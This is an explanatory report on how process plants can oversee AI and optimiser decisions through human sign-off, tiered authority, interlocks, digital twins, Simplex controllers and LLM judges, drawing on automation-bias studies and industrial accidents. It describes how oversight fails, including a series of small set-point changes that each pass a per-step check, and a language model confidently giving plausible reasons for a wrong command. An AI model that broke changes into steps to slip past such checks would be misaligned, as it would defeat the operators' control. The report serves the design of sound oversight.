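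The plant must also count bad proposals correctly. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 proposals are bad. The approver in the recipe example would stop 12 of them, approve the other eight, and wrongly reject about 500 sound ones. Nearly all her rejections would be mistakes, so the plant would learn very little about p by counting them. It needs to track what happens after each approved change and have engineers or a simulation assess the rejected ones.

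Where a failure could cause severe losses, engineers need more evidence than an operating record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, combines operating data with evidence about how developers built and verified the system, and makes cautious assumptions where knowledge is incomplete. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method called confidence bootstrapping. The developer calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period, and uses it to decide how widely to deploy the system. Safe operation then raises the bound. The initial bound still depends on the earlier evidence, so a plant would have to justify it with design analysis, simulation or an independent interlock.

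Safeguards should increase as software gains authority. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which advises smaller companies on AI agents, recommends better monitoring, sampling, incident handling and rollback before software moves from acting with approval to handling standard cases on its own. A plant can test rollback in advance, for example by restoring the previous day's settings during a quiet shift.

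### What should take authority back

Factories have long had rules for relaxing and restoring checks. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, describe those in a US military standard from 1963 for inspecting samples from batches of goods, called lots:

- After ten accepted lots in a row, inspectors may take smaller samples, provided that the total number of defects is low, production is continuous and the responsible authority agrees.
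- Under this reduced inspection, a single lot with too many defects brings back normal inspection.
- If inspectors reject two of the last five lots under normal inspection, they must apply a stricter limit until they have accepted five in a row.
- If the stricter inspection is still in force after ten lots, sampling stops until the manufacturer has dealt with the problem.

A process earns trust after ten good lots and loses it after one bad lot. Brown and Rutemiller also calculated how well the rules separate good processes from bad ones. In one plan with a 1 per cent quality limit, a process with exactly 1 per cent defects runs for an average of 661 lots before sampling stops. The average falls to 25 lots at 2 per cent defects and rises to more than 660,000 at half a per cent.

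Ten good lots would be far too short a record to rule out a rare, severe error, but a plant can use the same structure. If the optimiser on the isobutane column may act alone within narrow limits, one change that an engineer later judges bad could restrict it to giving advice until someone finds the cause. Manufacturing Today recommends that authority also shrink automatically when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. A new version of the model, a replaced sensor or a modified column would also make the old record less relevant.

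### New situations

The rule needs a value for p, and nobody has one for a situation that has never occurred. Supporters of tiers reply that the plant doesn't need p if it can detect that a case is new. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model can't determine the right answer from its data, from novel ones, which differ from its training data. Broken sensors and drift can both produce novel cases. A separate filter, which works with any model, can check for novel cases before the model makes a prediction.

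Chemical plants already send unfamiliar cases to a person. According to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), every layer of automatic control depends on the process staying within its design envelope, so control-room operators deal with abnormal situations by hand. But a filter for unfamiliar cases can recognise only what the sensors show, and the faulty analyser on the isobutane column gave an ordinary reading of 97.0 per cent.

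An operator who is asked to intervene may not know what to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. Automation with firm limits and a tested safe state may therefore be safer than automation that relies on an operator to step in. A plant can combine the two approaches by having the software hold the last good set point while it alerts the operator. This helps only if holding that set point is safe, which it may not be while pressure is rising.

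### Misplaced confidence

Deferring to a person based on the software's confidence fails when the software is confident but wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It suggests using a separate threshold for each class of answer.

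In the recipe example, suppose the software assigns at least 99.9 per cent confidence to each of 10,000 proposals. At most about ten should be bad. If engineers find 50, the real error rate is one in 200, and the plant is letting through proposals that should require approval. Panigrahi suggests checking whether the cases the system flags as uncertain are the ones that later need correction. The plant must also check some of the confident proposals, because reviewing only the uncertain ones would miss those 50.

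Engineers can then correct the threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which draws on past cases with known outcomes to guarantee an error rate without assuming a particular statistical distribution. This method can correct overconfidence under familiar operating conditions, but the usual guarantee requires new cases to come from the same conditions as the old ones, so drift or a new fault can invalidate it.

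### Small steps that add up

Software can make a large change through many small ones, each in the lowest tier. The three cuts of 0.4 points on the isobutane column would do this. Each cut passes the automated check, but with the faulty analyser, the three together take the product below specification within ten minutes of the first cut.

The grid competition by Marot and colleagues limited how often an agent could act on the same equipment and how much it could change at once. Such limits slow a series of changes but don't cap the total. A cumulative limit caps how far the changes can go before a person reviews them. If the column's operator had to approve any set point more than 0.8 points from the last one a person reviewed, the software could make the first two cuts, to 96.2. The third would wait for her approval while the true purity was still about 95.7, just above specification.

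She could still approve it without thinking, and the approved set point would then become the new starting point. The screen should also show the set point from a day or a week earlier, so that the overall change is visible.

### Pressure to lower the tier

Every sign-off takes time, so managers have a reason to move decisions into a lower tier. In Manufacturing Today, Will Dutton of the automation supplier UiPath says that companies with high volumes and low margins may be comfortable automating more of their routine decisions. Under the rule, this is justified if reviews cost more than they save, but thin margins alone are not a reason to automate, because a ruined reactor costs a low-margin company just as much as any other.

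A manager can also get the answer he wants by changing the estimates. If one recipe proposal in 200 is bad and a bad one costs €50,000, requiring approval gains the plant an average of about €90 per proposal. If he enters €5,000 for the loss instead, approval appears to cost more than it saves, and under the rule he should drop it.

Panigrahi would have operations leaders set the thresholds, because software suppliers and IT departments don't know what a missed fault costs on a particular line. But operations leaders also have production targets to meet. In *Recursive Governance*, the business owner assigns a score for the greatest potential harm, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. A plant could have its process safety engineer countersign the estimate of L, and require the same two signatures for any move to a lower tier.

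The second signature helps only if the engineer can refuse without suffering for it. The plant can also compare its estimates with the losses that later occur, which works well for common, minor mistakes. But it may go years without a severe loss, and until one occurs, an estimate that is far too low will look right.

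## How often human approvers stop a bad decision

The rule for when approval is worthwhile depends on the share of bad proposals that the approver stops. The recipe example used an invented figure of 60 per cent for that share. Researchers have measured how people respond to a machine's mistakes, but mostly in laboratories and rarely with plant operators.

### Complacency and automation bias

People who check machines fail in two main ways. They may watch an automatic system too loosely and miss its failures (complacency), or trust its suggestions too much (automation bias). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in each.

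Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The operator of the isobutane column was in that position at 14:05, when she had an alarm on another unit. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. An operator makes the first kind when she approves a bad set point, and the second when she overlooks a leak because the software proposed nothing about it. Parasuraman and Manzey report that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so reminding operators to check every proposal is unlikely to be enough.

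The evidence from people doing their own jobs is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers try to finish as many tasks as they can, so they have little reason to examine the machine's advice. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

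A plant operator who has to live with the consequences may therefore check more carefully than an online worker. But an expert in an experiment knows that researchers are watching and does not have to keep checking carefully through 144 proposals a shift for months.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Recent experiments have given people wrong AI suggestions on purpose or recorded what they did when the AI erred. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent. A control group that saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on these questions, so the wrong suggestions caused some of the errors, though people would have made others unaided.

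*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of cases in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both samples, they discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The 9 and 66 per cent figures come from experiments that count errors differently, so they are not directly comparable. The military study shows that approvers can also err by refusing good proposals, and the cost rule has to include those errors too.

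The design of the approval screen also affects how often people stop a bad decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. An approval screen that requires one click to accept a decision but a written explanation to reject it therefore encourages people to accept.

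None of these experiments asked plant operators to approve wrong set points or maintenance orders. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) used industrial tasks to compare a dashboard with a chat interface. It asked participants how willing they would be to rely on the system in future, but did not measure whether they accepted individual recommendations.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

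A company that adds an approver hopes the person and the software together will decide better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, an arrangement similar to sign-off.

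They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive value means that the combination did better:

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that ask people to choose between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
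| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. In one set of experiments, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the same experiments, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time at identifying birds, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made in every 100 cases.

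Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If that holds in plants, an operator adds little by approving routine energy-saving set points that software already chooses better than she does, unless she has information the software lacks. Explanations and confidence levels made no significant difference to performance on average, so a plant should not rely on them to improve a weak approver's decisions.

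The results varied widely between experiments, and few of the tasks resembled plant work. The experiments also measured average performance, so an approver who spoiled a few minor decisions but stopped one disaster would score poorly. A plant may accept slightly worse routine decisions to avoid one wrecked reactor.

### The formaldehyde plant simulator

The closest evidence to a test in a real plant comes from a group of experiments linked to the Politecnico di Torino. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25, and the analysis covered 87 of the 92 participants.

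The participants handled three faults. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and they had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In another, the nitrogen supply itself failed and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. The hardest fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Four groups worked with increasing support, starting from unranked alarms and paper procedures:

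| Support added | The two simpler faults | The alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms ranked by importance | Few differences | Fewer participants failed |
| Procedures on the screen instead of on paper | Faster response to one fault, more consistent performance on the other | No clear improvement |
| AI advice | Faster reactions and recovery, fewer alarms | More alarms acknowledged, but no other significant change |

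The AI detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and gave a shortened procedure that suited the situation, but it did not significantly change the error rate for any of the three faults. Ranking the alarms reduced errors during the alarm flood, but Amazu and colleagues ran 31 statistical tests on that change alone. One or two would probably have reached the usual significance threshold by chance, so the finding needs to be replicated.

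*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without the AI. Those with it reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next), and the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The abstract reports that awareness increased, which contradicts the detailed results. Within the AI group, however, participants who followed the advice more closely scored higher on one measure of awareness.

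These experiments could not measure how well people catch bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal and recorded how far each participant departed from them. A participant who rightly ignored a wrong recommendation would have seemed to perform badly.

The simulator included something like a sign-off, a purple button that participants had to press to accept an AI suggestion, although they still carried out the steps themselves. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants frequently overlooked this button. Several did not notice the suggestion at first, and many preferred the ordinary procedures, using the AI only when they were short of time. Participants stopped using the AI when it seemed to conflict with the procedures. One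 participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue.

A plant that kept only the record of button presses would therefore know little about who had considered which suggestion. The main studies differ in how closely they resemble sign-off:

| Study | What people did | Did it test responses to wrong advice? | Main difference from plant sign-off |
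|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Usually made the final choice after AI input | Indirectly, through overall accuracy | Mostly other fields; all errors count alike |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions | Yes | Different work and consequences |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Made decisions with AI advice | Yes | Participants were not plant operators |
| Amazu and colleagues | Handled plant faults, some with AI advice | No | People carried out the advice themselves |
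| Abbas and colleagues | Handled plant faults with or without AI advice | No | The AI's advice was the standard of success |

### The workload and rare mistakes

None of the experiments reproduced the workload of continuous approval. The optimiser on the isobutane column makes 288 proposals a day, or 144 in a twelve-hour shift. At two minutes each, an operator would spend 4.8 hours of the shift reviewing proposals for one set point. Three such columns would need 14.4 hours of review, which is longer than the shift. If the operator can spare only an hour for the 144 proposals, she has 25 seconds for each, which is enough to see whether a number looks normal but not to compare several instruments.

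Approvers spend most of this effort on proposals that need no correction. If 2 proposals in 1,000 are bad, an approver with the same rates as in the recipe example stops 1.2 of them on average and rejects about 50 sound ones, so only about one rejection in 43 is right. The reviews take 33 hours, or nearly 28 hours for each bad proposal stopped.

The approver's acceptance rate would not reveal that she approves four in ten of the bad proposals. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists several definitions of excessive reliance, one of which is an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. Her reliance is not excessive by that definition, because she accepts about 949 of every 1,000 proposals and 998 are sound.

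She also has a reason to become less strict. Her manager sees about 50 rejections that wasted energy and perhaps one that prevented a loss. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, can estimate what happens if she rejects fewer proposals. It assumes that every proposal arouses some suspicion and that she rejects those above a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound proposals and an identical curve, shifted upwards, for bad ones. Then

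h = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where h and f are again the shares of bad proposals she stops and sound ones she rejects, d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With h at 60 per cent and f at 5 per cent, d is about 1.9. If she moves only her threshold, the results change as follows:

| Sound proposals rejected, out of 998 | Share of bad proposals stopped |
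|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 33% |
| 50 (5%) | 60% |
| 200 (20%) | 85% |
| 268 (27%) | 90% |

People raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked observers to find tools in cluttered images. The observers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to a change of threshold, because observers could still tell the images apart as well as before. The column's bad proposals are five times rarer than the rare tools, although reviewing set points is a different task from searching for tools.

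### The credit for answering an alarm

Process engineers already put a number on operators' reliability, though for a different task. In a layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and how far each independent safeguard reduces the risk. A safeguard's risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the chance that it fails when needed. The usual practice gives an operator who answers an alarm a factor of no more than 10. Safety instrumented systems fall into bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that the plant seldom needs, the bands are:

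| Safeguard | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Operator answering an alarm | 1 in 10 or more | Up to 10 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a cooling failure would overheat a reactor once in ten years. An operator with a risk reduction factor of 10 reduces that to once in 100 years, while a SIL 2 system alone reduces it to between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years. An approver who stops 60 per cent of bad proposals has a risk reduction factor of only 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4). To reach 10, she would have to stop 90 per cent, which in the signal detection example means also rejecting more than a quarter of the sound proposals.

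A plant cannot simply assume that human sign-off reduces risk by a factor of 10, as engineers may for an operator's response to an alarm, because answering an alarm is usually easier. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a bad proposal may look like hundreds of sound ones. Before engineers assume that reduction, they also expect the alarm to have a written response, enough time for the operator to act, and a sensor that does not depend on the equipment that failed. An approver often has no written rule for when to refuse and sees the same readings as the software.

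Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) distinguishes planned operator actions from interventions, which are corrective steps after an alarm or a deviation. A sign-off is closer to a planned action because it is required whether or not anything has gone wrong. The article treats an operator's action as both a possible cause of an accident and a protection against one. A plant that requires sign-off should therefore include in its safety analysis the harm a wrong approval could cause, as well as the harm sign-off could prevent.

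### Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

The alarm credit assumes that the operator can find the alarm that matters. Operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales could not find it on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm had upset several units that morning. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column stayed shut, but the control system showed it as open, and the refinery kept pumping liquid into the column.

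The column overfilled, and liquid poured into the flare system and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The UK Health and Safety Executive, which investigated, reported that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Too many alarms had a high priority, and the screens gave no clear overview of the process.

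The operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped an automatic system that was working correctly. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

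Emergency cooling started automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, so they shut off one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, and about half the core melted.

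The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Operators at another American reactor, Davis-Besse, had made the same mistake in 1977 after a relief valve stuck open, but that reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. The shared error suggests that training and instruments were more to blame than the people on duty that morning.

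In both accidents, an instrument misled the crew about a valve, and it would have misled an approver who relied on it too. Three Mile Island also shows how much harm a wrong refusal can do. The crew there cut back the emergency cooling, and might well have refused it if it had needed their approval. Two accidents cannot show how often operators make mistakes, because successful interventions seldom lead to public inquiries.

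### Fewer and better-chosen requests

A plant can ask for approval only on doubtful or high-stakes proposals. Suppose a filter picks out 50 of the 1,000 column proposals, including both bad ones. Reviewing them takes 1 hour and 40 minutes instead of 33 hours. At the same rates as before, the approver still stops 1.2 bad proposals on average but rejects only 2 or 3 sound ones, so about a third of her rejections are right. However, she can't stop a bad proposal that the filter misses.

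Ranking the alarms in the formaldehyde simulator helped participants during the alarm flood but made little difference when alarms were few, which supports this approach. Telling participants where to focus worked less well. During the flood, a supervisor told them to attend only to the reactor alarm, but Amazu and colleagues report that none did so exclusively. Both findings concern alarms, so they are indirect evidence about approvals.

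### A judgement before the machine's answer

The plant can also have the operator record her own view before she sees the proposal. On the isobutane column, she might note whether the analyser reading is consistent with the column temperatures and whether a lower purity would be acceptable before she sees the optimiser's 96.6. *AI Knows Best?* supports this approach, since people in its control group, who had not seen the AI's wrong answers, made fewer mistakes.

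*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance.

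Other participants worked on parts of the questions without seeing the AI's answers. Their results did not show the same imbalance, but where the AI was right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw its top two answers. Where it was wrong, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Hiding the answers removed much of the benefit of good advice and did not clearly help people catch more mistakes. A plant that reveals the proposal after the approver has made a judgement may keep more of the benefit, but it needs a rule for when the two disagree. The extra step also takes time, so it suits a few important approvals better than 144 a shift.

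### Planted test errors

Airport security software regularly inserts images of forbidden items into X-ray pictures of real luggage to test the staff who check them. A plant could test its operators the same way with bad proposals, provided that the software blocks any that the operator accepts. These tests would measure h directly, which ordinary records cannot do when real mistakes are rare. If operators stop 36 of 60 planted errors, the estimate is 60 per cent, with a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. At one test per shift, 60 tests would take 60 shifts.

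Tests may also improve performance. In the 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, several attempts to correct the observers' threshold failed, but short practice periods with many targets and full feedback succeeded. The benefit lasted when targets became rare again. No comparable result exists for operators approving set points. Planted errors cover only mistakes that engineers thought of, so operators may do well on them yet miss an unfamiliar one.

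### A second approver

Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject a proposal, together stop 84 per cent of bad proposals if each alone stops 60 per cent. The chance that both miss one is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. Adding the second reviewer raises the risk reduction factor from 2.5 to 6.25, which is still below the credit given for an operator's response to an alarm. It also doubles the review time and raises the share of sound proposals rejected from 5 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

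This calculation is wrong if the second person trusts the first or if both look at the same faulty analyser. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so a second approver may not judge independently. The second approver should decide without seeing the first one's answer and, where possible, use a different instrument. Because of the cost, this safeguard is practical only for decisions such as a product release or a start-up.

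### A safe default when nobody answers

The software also needs a rule for when the operator doesn't respond in time. Participants in the formaldehyde simulator often failed to notice a suggestion or press the acceptance button, so a plant should not count a missing response as approval. On the isobutane column, letting an unanswered proposal expire usually wastes only a little energy.

None of the experiments compared different timeout rules, so the case for this default rests on reasoning and on those observations. Leaving things as they are is also not always safe. At Milford Haven, it meant pumping more liquid into a column that could not empty. Engineers have to choose a default for each kind of proposal and test it in advance. For some proposals, the default will be to reduce the feed or shut the unit down if nobody answers.

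## How often automated checks stop a bad decision

A plant that replaces sign-off with an automated check needs to know what share of bad proposals the check stops and what share of sound ones it rejects, just as it would for an operator. Fatigue doesn't affect the check, so it applies its rule the same way throughout a shift. But if a fixed rule lets a certain mistake through once, it will do so every time until an engineer changes the rule.

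Engineers can choose among six kinds of check, and often combine them:

| Check | What goes in | What it tests | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits and interlocks | A proposed value or a sensor reading | Whether the value crosses a fixed boundary | Accept, block or force a safe action | Bad values inside the boundary; false readings |
| Constraint check against a process model | The proposal, the plant's state, rules and equations | Whether the action is possible and permitted | Accept, or a list of broken constraints | Whatever the model leaves out |
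| Trial run on a digital twin | The proposal and a copy of the plant's state | How the process would respond over time | A predicted course and a verdict | Faults nobody modelled; differences between twin and plant |
| Switching to a trusted controller (Simplex) | Live readings | Whether the simpler controller could still keep the plant safe | Carry on, or switch | Safe but wasteful operation |
| Detection of unfamiliar conditions | Live readings and past records | Whether the readings resemble earlier operation | A score or a warning | Faults that produce ordinary readings |
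| A language model as judge | The plan, its explanation and plant information, as text | Whether the plan seems sound | A verdict, often with criticism | Mistakes the judge shares with the planner |

### Limits and interlocks

A fixed limit is easy to set up and verify. On the isobutane column, it rejects any purity set point outside the range from 95.5 to 98.5 per cent. It would accept a needlessly high set point of 98.4 per cent because that is within the range, even though it wastes steam all day.

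Interlocks are simple enough for engineers to test their logic thoroughly, but a sensor or valve can fail without anyone noticing, since the plant may not need it for years. A common estimate of the chance that a device has already failed when the plant needs it is

T ÷ (2 × M),

where T is the time between tests and M is the average time to failure. Take an invented level switch that fails once in 20 years on average. If staff test it every year, the chance is 2.5 per cent. If they test it every four years, it is 10 per cent. The estimate assumes that each test leaves the switch in working order.

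### Process models and digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of a plant, kept up to date with plant data, on which engineers or software can test an action before taking it. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares trial runs on a twin with symbolic checks, which test a proposal against a map of the plant. A symbolic check can confirm that a pump exists, that the plant may move from one operating mode to another, and that the valve positions suit the new mode. It takes very little computation and always gives the same answer for the same input, but it can't predict how the process will respond.

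Suppose a reactor produces 500 kilowatts of heat and its cooling system can remove at most 450. A symbolic check may accept a lower temperature set point because the number is within range, but a constraint check that includes the heat balance will reject it because the system can't remove enough heat. If the software also proposes cutting the feed by 15 per cent, and the heat falls proportionally to 425 kilowatts, the new operating point passes. The reactor might still overheat before the smaller feed takes effect.

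Testing an action on a digital twin first can catch a bad decision. The software copies the plant's current state, applies the action and calculates what would happen. The tutorial suggests accepting a recovery plan only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state soon enough, stays there, and doesn't need more from a valve or pump than it can deliver. For slow changes, it also recommends comparing the real process with the prediction while the change is under way.

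A simulated trial has to run long enough to catch delayed problems, since a 30-minute simulation will miss overheating that begins after 45 minutes. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for testing AI advice to plant operators, therefore sets the minimum length in the plant's own profile, where the AI cannot shorten it.

### A simpler controller in reserve

In the Simplex design, an advanced controller runs the plant only as long as a trusted decision module can hand over to a simpler, verified controller. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the advanced controller. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even when they have no access to the advanced controller's internals.

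The module must switch to the simple controller early enough to keep the process within its limits. Suppose the pressure in a vessel must not exceed 10 bar. The advanced controller can raise it by at most 0.2 bar a minute, and after the switch the pressure can rise another 0.5 bar before the simple controller reverses it. If the module checks every five minutes, it must switch at 8.5 bar (10 − 5 × 0.2 − 0.5). If it checks every minute, it can wait until 9.3 bar, which lets the advanced controller operate over a wider range of pressures.

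The module doesn't check whether an action is worthwhile, so an optimiser could waste energy indefinitely at 8 bar. The design also fails if the pressure gauge reads low or if engineers underestimate how fast the pressure can rise.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Two readings can each be ordinary but form a combination that the plant has never produced. In a distillation column, pressure and boiling temperature normally rise together. Let x and y be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance D, is given by

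D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

If pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 and both readings are 1.5 standard deviations high, the distance is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If the pressure is 1.5 standard deviations high and the temperature 1.5 low, the distance is 6.7. Separate limits of three standard deviations would accept both readings in the second case, but a check on the pair would raise a warning.

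Automated checks also raise false alarms. If readings from ten independent sensors follow a bell curve and software tests each sensor every five minutes against three-standard-deviation limits, the plant can expect about eight false alarms a day.

### A language model as judge

A second language model can check a plan for mistakes. This is useful for plans in ordinary language, which fixed rules can't easily test. But if the second model is built on the same model as the planner, it may make the same errors about the plant, and a convincing explanation may lead it to accept a bad action.

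*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Stuttgart, gives a reason to distrust language models' explanations of their decisions. Five models had to choose a control command in 100 test cases based on a laboratory production system. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the right command in every routine case but in only 41 per cent of exceptions, such as missing parts and sensor failures. Human raters still rated the plausibility of its reasons in the exceptions at an average of 4.0 out of 5. In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward and the right response was to alert a supervisor. The software instead ran the conveyor backwards, explaining that this might clear a jam.

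Xia counted any command that differed from the reference as wrong, so a few of the errors may have been harmless. Further training on recorded events and commands raised GPT-4o's score to 100 per cent on both routine events and exceptions. The same kind of training lowered a Mistral model's score on exceptions from 19 to 9 per cent, although its score on routine events improved. Plant operators who measure only the overall score would miss that decline.

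### Gates instead of an average

Misra and colleagues don't use a language model as the main judge. They point out that an AI can diagnose a fault correctly and still propose a bad action, for instance because it relies on a suspect flow meter or exceeds its authority. Their framework puts each proposal through five gates with fixed rules:

1. The record of the proposal is complete and fits the plant's description.
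2. The evidence is available, current and consistent.
3. The proposal addresses the relevant hazard, or hands the decision to someone else.
4. The AI has the authority to propose the action, and the action follows procedure.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A proposal that fails any gate gets no overall score. The framework ranks the others by a weighted average in which physical consequences count for 30 per cent. Without the gates, a proposal that scored zero on consequences and full marks on everything else would get 0.70 and rank above a safe proposal that scored 0.65 on every criterion.

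When the evidence is poor, Misra and colleagues' framework accepts waiting, verifying a reading or asking a person as valid answers. The framework is a sound design for a check, but they have not yet reported results for any model, so there is no evidence yet of how many bad proposals it would stop. They also wrote both of the available plant profiles themselves, and a profile with a wrong limit would consistently produce wrong verdicts.

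### A loop that lets the planner try again

Rejecting a bad proposal leaves the plant without a good one. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, describe a design in which the software tries again:

1. A monitoring agent watches the plant's readings and starts the process when one leaves its permitted range.
2. An action agent, which uses a language model, proposes a change of operating mode or new settings.
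3. A digital twin simulates the proposal.
4. A validation agent compares the simulated result with the plant's limits and either accepts the proposal or reports which limits it broke.
5. A reprompting agent turns that report into new instructions, and the action agent proposes something else.

If the software finds nothing acceptable within a fixed number of attempts, control should pass to a cautious fallback or a human operator.

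In the first test, the models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on randomly generated maps of 4 to 25 states. The check walked through each route and looked for steps that the map did not allow. Averaged over the ten map sizes, the results were:

| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
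| A small Llama model | 53% | 61% |

Retries corrected all the OpenAI models' mistakes but few of Llama's. Vyas and Mercangöz report that models often proposed a rejected route again, despite instructions to avoid it. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The abstract mentions 180 maps, while the tables imply 200. For GPT-4o-mini on the smallest maps, a quarter of first attempts failed and all the runs eventually succeeded, yet the reported average number of retries is zero.

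More importantly, the check could not miss an invalid route, because the map alone determined which routes were valid in the test. A real plant can differ from its map, for example when a valve on the route has seized. The test shows that a language model can work with an exact check, but not that a plant needs a language model for this task, since ordinary search algorithms also find routes on such maps reliably.

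In the second test, the software had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. One check tested whether a proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target, and another tested whether the heater power stayed within limits. A conventional PID controller did better than the software. With the older GPT-3.5 model, the average error was about 35 per cent higher than with PID on the physical heaters and almost three times as high on the twin.

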